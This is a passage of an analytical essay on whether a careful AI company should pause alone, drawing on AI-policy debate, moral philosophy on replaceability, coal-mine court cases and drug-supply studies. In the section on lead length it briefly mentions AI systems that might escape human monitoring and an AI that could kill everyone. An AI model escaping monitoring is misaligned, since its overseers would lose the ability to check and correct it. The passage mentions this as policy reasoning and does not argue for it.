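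*Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Alexander's own blog earlier in 2026, had already pointed out that the best-known advocates of a pause were not asking for a unilateral one, at least from countries. It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants enough major powers to declare that they are willing to stop, so that none is put at a disadvantage. It also quotes David Krueger, who spoke at a round of protests for a pause and proposed that company leaders agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else. According to Irving, *Against SURA* admits deep in the text that it is arguing against a strawman.

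Irving disputes the idea that it is easier to ask a company to promise to stop if its rivals do than to ask it to stop alone. A company that makes such a promise must later act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies tend not to do. Simply stopping requires no such judgement. But Irving's plan requires a similar judgement later, when someone has to decide that no rival has followed. A rival could keep the company idle by continuing to say that it was considering a pause. Fixing an end date in advance would avoid much of this problem, but it would also tell rivals exactly how long they have to wait.

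The AI Futures Project, whose list of plans Alexander simplified to get his Plan A and Plan C, favours a national version. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the group, recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to reach an international deal. Development would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, and even then it would go as slowly as possible without losing to China. Alexander would instead race at first and stop near the end.

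### Who has to make the case

Mowshowitz puts the burden of proof on the builders. If you are helping to build something that might kill everyone, he argues, the obvious course is to stop and tell others to stop, and "you need a damn good reason" to carry on. A company that accepts this has to show that its presence makes things better, not just that stopping might not work.

He doesn't claim that nobody could meet that burden. He agrees with Alexander that Plan A may fail and that many good outcomes would come through Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He thinks Plan C would suffer if every careful person left the industry, but he disagrees with Alexander about smaller steps. If a few more of these people resigned and publicly explained why, he expects the effect to be good on balance, even for Plan C, though he admits it's unclear whether it would help or hurt. He also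 says that his practical differences with Alexander are smaller than they look.

A company can raise awareness without stopping. An essay read on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025) urged people who joined AI labs for safety reasons to say publicly that they would prefer a ban on AGI. A company could say the same without giving up any of its lead, so this demand is easier to meet than the rest of SURA.

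Alexander used analogies to answer the charge of helping to build a doomsday machine, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Ben Pace, 2026) quotes them at length. He considers war evil but would not ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert. He would like a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons but does not think a country should scrap its own while its enemies keep theirs. He says his first choice is still a pause agreed by governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. If both fail, he sees no reason to press the better side to give up.

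Pace offers a different comparison, in which Mexican drug cartels arm themselves to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens raises a militia to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it managed to break up one of these forces, should reward the other.

The analogies differ in two ways. Ukraine's defence is unlikely to destroy the world if it succeeds, whereas an AI company's success might, so Pace's comparison is closer on that point. But Pace's Mexican government can stop both armies, while Alexander is writing about a world in which nobody has been able to stop all the companies. A government that could stop them all should do so, but a company deciding what to do on its own doesn't have that power, so Pace's analogy is less useful to it.

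### What a lone pause would have to achieve

A commenter in the forum thread *isn't your squiggle model talking about whether racing is good* objected that another post had assumed, without saying so, that a lone pause makes nobody else more likely to pause. The commenter wanted numbers, such as a 30% chance that AI can be used to align AI and an increase of only 3 percentage points in the chance of a global pause if one company pauses alone.

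With two more numbers, these are enough for a rough calculation. Suppose things go well with probability a if there is a global pause, and with probability c if there isn't one but the careful company stays in the race. If the company stops alone, the chance of a global pause rises from q to q + d, but the chance of success without one falls from c to c − l. Stopping then improves the overall odds if

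d(a − c) > (1 − q − d)l.

Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening (q) and a 90% chance of success if it does (a). The commenter's figures are a 30% chance of success for the fallback and a 3-point rise in the chance of a global pause if one company stops alone. With these numbers, stopping alone helps if it lowers the fallback's chance of success by less than about 2 points, to no lower than 28%. If Alexander is right that losing the careful companies would badly damage Plan C, the drop would be larger than that and stopping alone would not help. If stopping alone raised the chance of a global pause by 10 points instead of 3, it would help as long as the fallback's chance of success fell by less than 7.5 points.

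Pessimism about alignment also favours stopping. If Plan C had only a 5% chance of working, a pause by one company that added 3 points to the chance of a global pause would be worthwhile even if it cut that 5% by more than half. People who agree about how companies behave can therefore disagree about SURA. Irving's plan instead makes l smaller by letting the company return to the race, without needing a larger d.

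All of these numbers are guesses. Some of the facts behind them, though, are open to investigation.

### How long the lead is

Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, gives an economic reason for protecting a lead. Monitoring an AI closely during training costs money, and so does delaying whenever something looks risky. A company can afford these precautions only if it is ahead of the trailing companies and has some market power. If the leaders paused now, Decker argues, the others would catch up, and competition would push everybody towards riskier choices. (Mechanize, an AI start-up, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of it.)

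The lead he wants to protect appears to be short. *AI #195* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in mid-November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one general capability index and trailed it by three points on another. CA23 expects Anthropic to end up with a usable lead of less than a month. Alexander's illustrations use leads of two and six months. But in Gan's scenario, making the final model acceptably safe takes at least 17 months, even if a lab devotes all its computing power to safety. Lifland thinks many years are necessary.

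A short lead weakens the case on both sides. It leaves Plan C with almost no lead time to use. It also limits the direct effect of a lone pause. If the other companies continue at the same speed, the pause delays the frontier by at most the length of the leader's lead, which is one month if the nearest rival is a month behind. Any larger benefit has to come from the pause's effect on other people's decisions.

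Released models are an imperfect guide to the lead, since a company may be holding back a stronger one. Better evidence would be the dates when each company's internal models first reached the same score on the same test, reported by evaluators with access to several companies. The size of the lead also depends on which companies count as careful, because Alexander's plan relies on their joint lead. Anthropic has hardly any lead if OpenAI would race on, but if the two would pause together, the relevant gap is between them and the next company.

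Decker also opposes pausing yet because he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, partly because there aren't enough robots for an AI to survive a catastrophe it caused. He thinks a pause now would use up the lead before it was needed. Lifland's group wants the pause at once. Evidence that AI systems could run research on their own, or escape human monitoring for long periods, would count against Decker. Slow progress on both abilities over the next year would support waiting.

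Decker also argues that nobody will ever be certain that alignment has been solved, so a pause until we are certain would be permanent. If he is right, Plan C has a similar problem, because it ends with the release of a system whose makers can't be certain that it is aligned. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a permanent stop is unlikely because people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She also considers the harm from stopping too much tiny compared with the harm from stopping too little.

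### Whether other companies would follow

In its remark about changing the front-runner, Anthropic assumes that rivals would carry on. Some evidence suggests that they might be willing to slow down. Dave Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that both Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal for a slower pace. But agreeing with an essay doesn't commit either of them to slowing down, and each might prefer that someone else start first.

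Irving's pause would itself provide the missing evidence about whether rivals would follow. If they cancelled or postponed large training runs within a few weeks, the claim that nobody follows would be false. If they hired more staff and bought more computing power instead, the company would learn that after losing a few weeks. Before pausing, a company could look for weaker evidence by asking its rivals to accept inspections that would reveal a breach, since a rival that intends to cheat has a reason to refuse. In some of the race models discussed earlier, restraint can be stable when the danger is great enough and each firm can see what the other is doing.

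If rivals didn't follow, it would still be hard to tell why. They might ignore a six-week pause because they expected it to end, but respond differently to one without an end date. A short pause would set a company back less, but it also makes Irving's proposal less persuasive.

### Whether China would take the lead

Amodei's first reason for rejecting a pause is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This is a much stronger argument against a national ban, or a pause by all the leading American companies, than against one company stopping alone. If Anthropic alone had stopped in November 2026, OpenAI would have been in front with a model about as good, and the American lead over China would hardly have changed that day. Over time the United States would have lost Anthropic's contribution to further progress, which matters more.

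Even supporters of a pause accept part of the argument when the rival is China. Lifland writes that the American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown that safety requires. He concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary, and faults Amodei for seeming to think that the United States could make the risk very small mostly by slowing down at home. But Amodei has proposed safety talks with China, combined with continued export limits, and he welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two differ more over the order of steps, since Lifland would pause first to make the offer believable, while Amodei would keep building during negotiations.

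Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is giving his own views, tries to take both dangers seriously in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He argues that people who rule out restraint have to face the possible futures in which humanity needs more time to survive, and that their policy for those futures amounts to "our plan is to die". He wants society to start "building the brakes" so that it can slow down if stronger evidence shows that it must.

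Slowing AI development is possible because frontier AI needs huge numbers of advanced chips, which come from a specialized supply chain. Governments can control chips more easily than ideas, but as algorithms improve, chips outside their control can do more, so a pause becomes harder to maintain the longer it lasts. The replacement rate r therefore rises over time. Carlsmith also worries that a pause could give ground to authoritarian governments, concentrate power in whoever manages it, or provoke a backlash. An international body that approved new models as safe might have to share valuable algorithms among countries that distrust each other.

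Whether China would race through an American pause depends on its government's intentions, and the participants offer little direct evidence about those. Krueger says he concentrates on America because China has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating. It would support his view if the Chinese government accepted limits that foreigners could verify, for example by inspecting data centres. Refusing such limits while expanding its largest training projects during an American pause would support Amodei's view.

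The effect of an American pause also depends on how fast Chinese developers would progress without American frontier models to follow. Some Americans call the makers of Chinese open-weight models "distillation attackers", meaning that they train their models on the outputs of American ones. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, finds it hard to take the insult seriously. But if there is much truth in it, Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, and an American pause would slow both. If Chinese models would improve at the same rate without new American releases, a pause would slow only American progress.

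### Whether staying in the race changes rivals

One test of Amodei's claim about influence is already under way. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts who check a company's safety work with roughly an employee's access. By mid-November, Mowshowitz was preparing to write about OpenAI's new "somewhat embedded" evaluators.

That fits the race to the top, but political pressure may have influenced OpenAI as much as Anthropic's example did. Amodei reports that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. The evidence would be stronger if rivals copied a practice without government pressure, even though it was expensive or slowed them down. Records showing that a company changed its policy after losing a job candidate to Anthropic would also help. If rivals adopted only practices that took little money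 or time, the race to the top would be too weak to offset much acceleration.

CA23, who considers Anthropic's overall strategy deeply flawed, still grants that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. That benefit has to be weighed against how much competition from Anthropic sped up its rivals, which nobody in the dispute has measured.

### Whether a company can judge its own carefulness

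The case for staying in assumes the company is more careful than whoever would replace it. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that every faction can say this about itself. He compares Plan C with a bluntly domineering post by an American technology entrepreneur. Alexander's tone is far more thoughtful, but Buterin finds the same reasoning in both: AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should build it before the bad guys do.

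Buterin borrows Alexander's own distinction between asymmetric weapons, such as logical debate, which are stronger in the hands of people who are right, and symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work equally well for anybody. He argues against Alexander that a lead in AI is a symmetric weapon, since chips and engineers are as useful to a reckless company as to a careful one. Buterin also thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, but if everyone followed the reasoning behind Plan C, everyone would race.

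Alexander replied that he does prefer bargaining, and objects only to surrender once bargaining has failed. This answers the charge that he is too eager for conflict. But if careful and careless companies would both call themselves careful, outsiders can't use that description to tell them apart. The field's history offers little reassurance, since OpenAI's founders distrusted Google's AI lab, two of them came to distrust Musk, and people who had worked at OpenAI then started Anthropic. This doesn't prove that the companies are equally careful, but it does mean that outsiders need evidence beyond what the companies say about themselves.

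Motives make self-assessment even harder. The forum post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes status-driven people who persuade themselves that they must reach superintelligence first because they will do it most safely. They work alongside people who sincerely want to help, and their views spread. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf makes a similar point about money. When Amodei called for a slowdown, his company was winning the race and preparing to go public, and Karpf observes that he was not concerned enough to delay the offering. Karpf also doubts the value of embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to bank regulators, but those regulators matter because the government can impose serious penalties.

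Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or large parts of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. He has also proposed a law that would let the government block dangerous training and releases, so he is not asking the public to rely on his judgement forever. Lifland expects many problems with giving the government that power, but supports it because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own activities.

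Outside tests can settle part of the question. CA23 considers it obvious that Anthropic's models misbehave less than OpenAI's in ordinary ways, and independent evaluators could check this by running the same tests on both. But Plan C requires a company to stop when its lead is worth the most, and no test of a model can show whether the company's owners would do that.

A company's willingness to make smaller sacrifices hints at whether it would stop alone. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the law should make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one. For now, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland's group estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the shorter one, if kept up, by about two weeks. So even the company most associated with caution has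 chosen a wait about a fifth as long as the one its chief executive wants the law to require of everybody. Competition may well justify the difference, but the pressure would be greater on a company deciding whether to use up its lead by pausing. Anthropic could make a promise to pause easier to believe by publishing in advance which capabilities would trigger the pause, how long it would last, and who outside the company would confirm that it had begun.

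## Whether the fact that someone else would do it excuses the doer

Even if a supplier is right that someone else would step in, it may still be wrong to go ahead. The British philosopher Bernard Williams tested this in 1973 with the story of George, a new doctor of chemistry who can't find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research into chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. In the University of Notre Dame's text, *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"*, the older man replies that he isn't keen on it either, but that the job won't go away if George refuses, and that someone else will take it and pursue the research with far more zeal.

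In the break-even condition, r is 1 and k is above 1, so refusing increases the harm. George's family also needs the money. Under utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences for everyone's wellbeing, he should clearly take the job.

Williams thinks George has a strong reason to refuse that the calculation leaves out. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of lecture notes, explains that for Williams people have projects and commitments, things they want to happen or to do. The lecturer's example is caring for his son, who is not the neediest child in the world. If a father would drop that commitment whenever another child needed him more, he would hardly be committed to his son. Similarly, George is committed to opposing chemical weapons, and utilitarianism would require him to help make them because of what another chemist would do. Williams says George would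 then lose his integrity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to keep moral theory from alienating people from their deepest values.

Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs consequences. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim can save 19 people by killing one who would otherwise die with them. Williams supposed that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should kill the one, but objected that utilitarians reach this answer too easily. So he allows that what others will do can matter a great deal, and denies only that it settles the question by itself.

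### Harm that nobody seems to cause

Williams's objection depends on George's commitments, but two other philosophers looked for a fault in the excuse that would apply to anyone. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Jonathan Glover (1975) treats "if I don't do it, someone else will" as one of several arguments that a single act hardly matters. He thinks the argument is very hard to challenge, especially for people who judge decisions mainly by their consequences.

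In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes and eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred baked beans. The next week the bandits have doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed no one, although the villagers are just as hungry as the week before.

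Glover answers with the principle of divisibility, under which we should count a harm too small to notice as a fraction of a noticeable harm, not as zero (Pomona College, *Ethical Theory Spring 2021*, 2021). Each bandit has taken a hundredth of a lunch from a hundred people, which adds up to one lunch. The principle works when each act adds a little to the total, but not when nothing changes until the total reaches a threshold. In an election, for example, one more vote for a candidate who is already winning easily adds nothing.

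Even if the excuse is sometimes sound, people who were taught it would use bad versions of it to rationalize terrible behaviour. A consequentialist might therefore want to keep it "esoteric", known only to a few. That would be odd for a moral argument, and it gives the public a reason to be wary of anyone who uses this one.

The bean case doesn't quite answer someone who expects to be replaced. If one bandit stays home, each villager keeps a bean, but if a reserve bandit takes his place, the villagers keep none. Derek Parfit discusses a closer case in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people, X and Y, shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. His death is overdetermined, meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause. Given what Y did, X's shot made no difference, and the same is true of Y's. If we judge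 each act only by the difference it made, neither X nor Y did anything wrong, which is absurd.

Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He limited the set to the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without that limit, the set could include the acts of people who are not to blame, such as Fred Astaire, because the victim would also have survived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently.

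Under this rule, the excuse is sometimes valid. In another of Parfit's cases, X has given a man a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that kills the poisoned man at once. Parfit thinks Y should do it, because the man was about to die anyway and X alone is responsible for his death.

The rule fits a market in which several suppliers are already selling. It fits less well when one supplier sells and another would start only if the first stopped, because the second supplier has done nothing yet and so there is no second harmful act to include in the set. Kagan (2011) describes the wider difficulty consequentialists face when the results are bad if enough people act, yet no one person's act seems to change the outcome.

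Parfit gave up the appeal to groups. In *What We Together Do*, a rough, unfinished draft, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we can always judge each act separately (Parfit 1988). He argued that our decisions about how to act should depend on what we have reason to believe at the time. If neither gunman knew about the other, each had reason to think he was killing someone, so each acted wrongly. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each made it more likely that the other would, so each acted wrongly in agreeing. The hard case is a gunman who made no agreement but is certain that the other will fire. Parfit thought we would then have to ask why this gunman fired, and that he might deserve blame for his motive.

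This approach works for a substitute who hasn't acted yet. Parfit argued that if holding back requires no sacrifice, and there is any chance that enough others will do the same, one should hold back. If it does require a sacrifice, one should weigh that against the chance. Suppose a dealer is 99% sure that a rival would supply the same weapons otherwise, and that the weapons will kill 1,000 people. On average, his decision to sell adds ten deaths. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit had used the same arithmetic to defend voting. A vote with a one in a hundred million chance of deciding an American presidential election can still be worth casting, because the result affects some two hundred million people. "Someone else would probably have done it" is therefore a poor excuse when the harm is large, unless the other person would have done more damage.

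### Replaceability in the choice of a career

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), William MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, gives a detailed defence of doing what someone else would otherwise do. He begins with good deeds. If Sophie takes a job with a charity and saves ten lives a week, but the next applicant would have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week.

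MacAskill then applies the same subtraction to harm. Sophie could take a better-paid job as an engineer for a petrochemical company and give much of her salary away. If she refused, another engineer would do the work and the company would probably emit just as much carbon dioxide. Her taking the job would make nobody worse off, and her donations would help some people. He argues that the world's worst-off people, if they were well informed, would all ask her to take it.

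This reasoning requires Sophie and her replacement to harm the same people. A trader who speculates in wheat may hurt different people from those her replacement would have hurt, and the people she hurts can complain that she made them worse off. For such cases MacAskill relies on a second condition, that she foresees the harm but doesn't intend it. He compares a trader who does less harm than her replacement would have to someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. If she does as much harm or more, her donations have to do far more good than her trading does harm. He doubts, for example, that it would be right to bomb a factory and kill 100 civilians as a side effect in order to save 101 others.

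MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis. Schindler used the money he made to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. MacAskill challenges anyone who objects to harmful jobs to explain why Schindler acted well. But people admire Schindler because he undermined the work and spent the money on rescues. His example gives little support to someone who would do the job as well as anybody else and keep the pay.

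MacAskill is willing to grant that George should refuse. But he replies that many people choosing a career have no deep commitment against the job in question, and that others are mistaken to have one. A climate campaigner who hates oil companies only because she wants less warming might serve that aim better by working for one and funding climate projects. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to support Karl Marx. This is a good reply when someone is committed to a result. But if George is committed to not making chemical weapons himself, nothing about his replacement shows that he is mistaken.

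Todd (2012), who is sympathetic to MacAskill's approach, argues in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, a thesis on replaceability, that comparing a worker with his or her replacement is too simple, because one replacement sets off a chain of others. If George takes the weapons job, the zealous chemist still needs work. He may go to another weapons laboratory and displace someone less zealous, in which case George has slowed down one laboratory and sped up another.

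80,000 Hours, the careers organization that MacAskill and Todd founded, published a partial correction in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015). The article advises readers to question anyone who uses replaceability to argue that a job has little impact, because being confident of this requires a detailed analysis like the one the organization had done for doctors. It also suggests asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you, and points out that people who are well suited to a job are probably not especially replaceable. This last point applies to harmful jobs too, since the better someone is at the work, the less likely a replacement is to do as much damage.

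The forum post *There are at least four ways of thinking about replaceability* starts from the total difference between a world in which you do something and a world in which you don't. Its author is sure that comparing yourself only with your replacement is the wrong way to measure this difference, but is less sure that the error matters much in practice. The author sees a 20% chance that this comparison and a still simpler method lead people into substantially wrong career decisions at least 10% of the time.

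Replaceability can also hide how much harm a whole profession does. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog quotes a Wall Street veteran named Allen, who asks how much everyone involved in mortgage securitization would have to give to charity to undo the harm they caused. His answer is "More than they have ever made." He is talking about the whole industry, so we can't infer from his answer what would have changed if one trader had refused to take part. But if each trader subtracts the harm that others would have done in their place, the harms they answer for individually can add up to far less than the harm they did together.

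### Selling arms for an atrocity

MacAskill defends only some harmful jobs. He classes work in the arms industry, petrochemicals and some kinds of finance as "morally controversial". He calls the work of hit men, concentration camp guards and child traffickers "reprehensible", and does not defend taking such a job to fund good causes. He argues that a morally sensitive person could hardly bear to do it and would lose the ability to persuade others to give. He adds that the reasons against these jobs that don't depend on consequences are typically much stronger.

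Selling rifles to a militia that is planning a massacre doesn't fit neatly into either class. The dealer needn't intend any deaths, since he would be just as happy if the buyers paid and never used the rifles. If a rival would sell them the same rifles, the sale leaves no victim worse off, and if the dealer gives his profit to refugees, it leaves some people better off. Both of MacAskill's conditions seem to hold, so he would have to reject the sale for the reason he rejects working as a camp guard. Camp guards are replaceable too, so their work must be wrong for some reason other than that nobody else would do it. A rival's willingness to sell therefore doesn't make the dealer's sale right.

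A strict consequentialist would instead have to say what Parfit says in his draft, that killing is wrong only if it shortens the victim's life. By that standard, a dealer who is certain that his rival would sell has done the victims no harm, and we can blame him only for his motives. Many people will find this hard to accept. Parfit himself quotes a stricter view from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, who think the law should treat an attempt to kill someone as murder if it fails only because something else kills the victim first.

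The rival would matter more if the dealer meant to cheat the militia by selling it ammunition that doesn't work. His position would then be like Schindler's, and the intended victims would want him to win the contract, because the rival's ammunition does work. A dealer who supplies working ammunition doesn't help them. At best, he can say he added no deaths to the total, which doesn't explain why he should be allowed to profit from those deaths.

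### Two courts and the coal that others would mine

Courts have also heard the argument that others would do the same harm anyway. In two coal cases, judges treated this mainly as a factual claim and asked for evidence.

In the earlier case, *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit called the assumption of perfect substitution irrational. E&E News described that assumption as a recurring argument in federal coal leasing. The leases would extend the life of two Wyoming mines that produced about a fifth of the country's coal. Burning the coal would release some 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, equal to about 6% of American emissions in 2008. The Bureau of Land Management expected other mines to replace the coal if it refused the leases, and said the replacement would probably cost more and do more environmental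 damage, which is a form of the claim that restraint makes things worse.

The higher cost undermined the Bureau's argument, because power companies have a reason to use less coal if replacement coal costs more. A government forecast the Bureau relied on projected that if coal cost 52% more in 2030, Americans would burn 16% less. The Bureau replied that demand for electricity was growing. But demand can grow and still be lower than it would have been with cheaper coal, and the court found no evidence that the Bureau had considered the effect of price.

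The court held on these grounds that the Bureau had acted arbitrarily. Judge Baldock agreed about the economics but declined to join the court's remarks on climate science. The judges ordered the Bureau to redo its environmental analysis but didn't cancel the leases. Companies were already mining three of them. American environmental law allows an agency to choose the more harmful option if it discloses rational reasons for doing so. The court therefore never decided whether leasing the land for coal was wrong.

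An Australian court had more freedom to decide that question. The barrister Josie Walker (2019), in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning [2019] NSWLEC 7*, explains that the case was a planning appeal in which the judge decided on the merits whether a coal mine should go ahead. Gloucester Resources wanted to mine coking coal, which steelmakers use, at Rocky Hill in New South Wales. The mine and its coal would cause emissions equivalent to at least 37.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. An expert for the company, Dr Fisher, argued that if Australia didn't supply the coal, investment would go to mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. Fisher said emissions might even rise as a result, since Australian mines had some of the world's highest environmental standards.

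Chief Judge Brian Preston of the NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) rejected both claims as unproven. The company had given no evidence about prices or how readily other coal could replace its own. India was already taxing coal and tightening pollution rules, and developing countries might follow Australia's example by refusing new mines. The two experts on coal demand also agreed that other Australian mines, operating or already approved, could meet the demand.

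AUSPUBLAW's *Wrong place, wrong time* (2019) says Preston's review of the expert evidence allowed him to dismiss the "market substitution" defence. The evidence about other Australian mines weakens the claim that mining would move to places with lower standards, so k is probably close to 1. But it also makes it more likely that somebody would replace the coal, which raises r. If other Australian mines replaced all of it, refusing this mine would save no emissions. Preston didn't estimate how much they would replace.

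He also gave an argument that relies less on such estimates. If a mine's environmental impact is unacceptable, he wrote, it "remains unacceptable regardless of where it is caused", and the possibility of another mine doing the same damage is no reason to approve this one. This is persuasive for noise, dust and a spoiled view, because refusing the mine spares the people who live nearby whatever happens elsewhere. It is harder to apply to the climate, which warms by the same amount wherever the coal comes from. In that case the argument needs something like Parfit's original claim, that it can be wrong to take part in harm that many people cause together.

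Preston quoted a 2018 judgment in which the Hague Court of Appeal made this point more directly. The Netherlands had argued that its emissions were tiny and that it couldn't solve a global problem alone. The court replied that if this were a defence, every state could use it by pointing to the others, and nobody would have an effective legal remedy.

Preston held that the mine's planning, visual and social effects were enough to refuse it, and treated its contribution to climate change as a further reason, so his answers on substitution didn't decide the case by themselves. Gloucester Resources did not appeal before the deadline in May 2019, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning*, so no higher court reviewed his reasoning. His reasoning still influenced later decisions. Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources Case*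 reports that in September 2019 the state's planning commission rejected a large coal mine at Bylong on similar climate grounds.

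## What happened when goods were banned or made hard to get

Researchers have better evidence about substitutes for alcohol, drugs and tobacco than the court had about coal in the Rocky Hill case, because governments have often banned these goods or cut off their supply suddenly enough to allow a comparison. In some cases people barely replaced the restricted good, while in others the substitute killed as many people as the restriction saved.

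### Drinking under Prohibition

From 1920 to 1933 the United States banned making and selling alcoholic drinks. Illegal sales went unrecorded, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated how much people drank from statistics on deaths, mental health and crime. Consumption fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose over the next several years to 60 or 70%. If everything people drank under the ban counts as a substitute for legal drink, the replacement rate r started at about 0.3 and roughly doubled. For the ban to increase total harm, illegal drink had to be more than three times as harmful as legal drink at first, but only about one and a half times as harmful later.

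This method partly mixes r with the relative harm, k, because it counts a death from alcohol as evidence of drinking whether the victim drank a lot or drank something poisonous. If bootleg liquor was more dangerous than legal liquor, people drank less than the estimates suggest, so r was lower and k higher. The product of the two is less affected, because alcohol deaths are themselves part of the harm.

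A nationwide ban also leaves no unaffected part of the country for comparison, so Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, looked at state bans as well. These had a minimal effect on deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause, perhaps because drinkers could bring alcohol in from the next state. Federal measures before 1920 may also have contributed to an earlier fall in cirrhosis, in which case a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate Prohibition's effect. Cirrhosis deaths are also an awkward measure of drinking because they fall soon after heavy drinkers stop, but can take years or decades to rise after people start drinking heavily again.

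In a later paper, *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, Miron (1999) concluded that the ban had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. Drinkers may have cared little about price, or the ban may have made alcohol more attractive. He found some support in the data for another explanation, that prices didn't rise much because illegal sellers could cheaply evade taxes and regulations.

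Miron and Zwiebel found that people drank virtually the same amount just after repeal as in the last years of Prohibition. This could mean that the ban had stopped holding consumption down. *Did Prohibition Really Work?* argues instead that Prohibition changed people's drinking habits and kept affecting consumption per person long after repeal. Repeal came during the Great Depression, when many people had less to spend on drink, so drinking levels just after repeal can't show which explanation is right.

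### Cutting off methamphetamine and heroin

Bootleggers could make liquor almost anywhere from ordinary ingredients, but methamphetamine producers in the 1990s relied on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. These chemicals also go into cold remedies and came from nine factories worldwide, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*. In mid-1995 the US government disrupted this supply. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. They found no sign of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

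The price returned to its original level within four months, according to *The War on Drugs*. The health effects lasted longer, but Pollack notes in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* that they had largely gone after about 18 months. So r was well below 1 at first and close to 1 by the end of 1996, but the crackdown still prevented harm in between.

According to a passage from the study's conclusion, quoted in the blog post *It's hard to change a market*, the early success was due to "a highly concentrated input supply market" and probably could not easily be repeated with cocaine or heroin. American states later restricted sales of medicines containing the ingredients. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimates that these laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%. The amount of methamphetamine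 available may have fallen by less, because larger producers elsewhere could supply the same users.

The evidence on controls on drug ingredients is mixed. Giommoni's *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* reviews twelve studies, all led by the same researcher, that link such controls to lower drug purity and less demand for treatment and hospital care. In the Czech Republic, where many small producers made methamphetamine, *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that controls didn't necessarily reduce the market or the number of poisonings, and that organised crime became more involved. If the controls caused that change, more dangerous suppliers replaced amateurs, as the displacement argument predicts.

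Heroin suddenly became scarce across Australia around the start of 2001, and the shortage lasted much longer than the methamphetamine one. *Examining the Long-Term Effects of the 2001 Australian Heroin Shortage* (Moore and Schnepel, 2017) cites an estimate that the price of a pure gram rose by more than 700% in under six months. *The "lessons" of the Australian "heroin shortage"* (Degenhardt, Day and colleagues, 2006) reports that opioid deaths among people aged 15 to 54 fell from 1,116 in 1999 to 386 in 2001 and stayed at about that level for the next three years.

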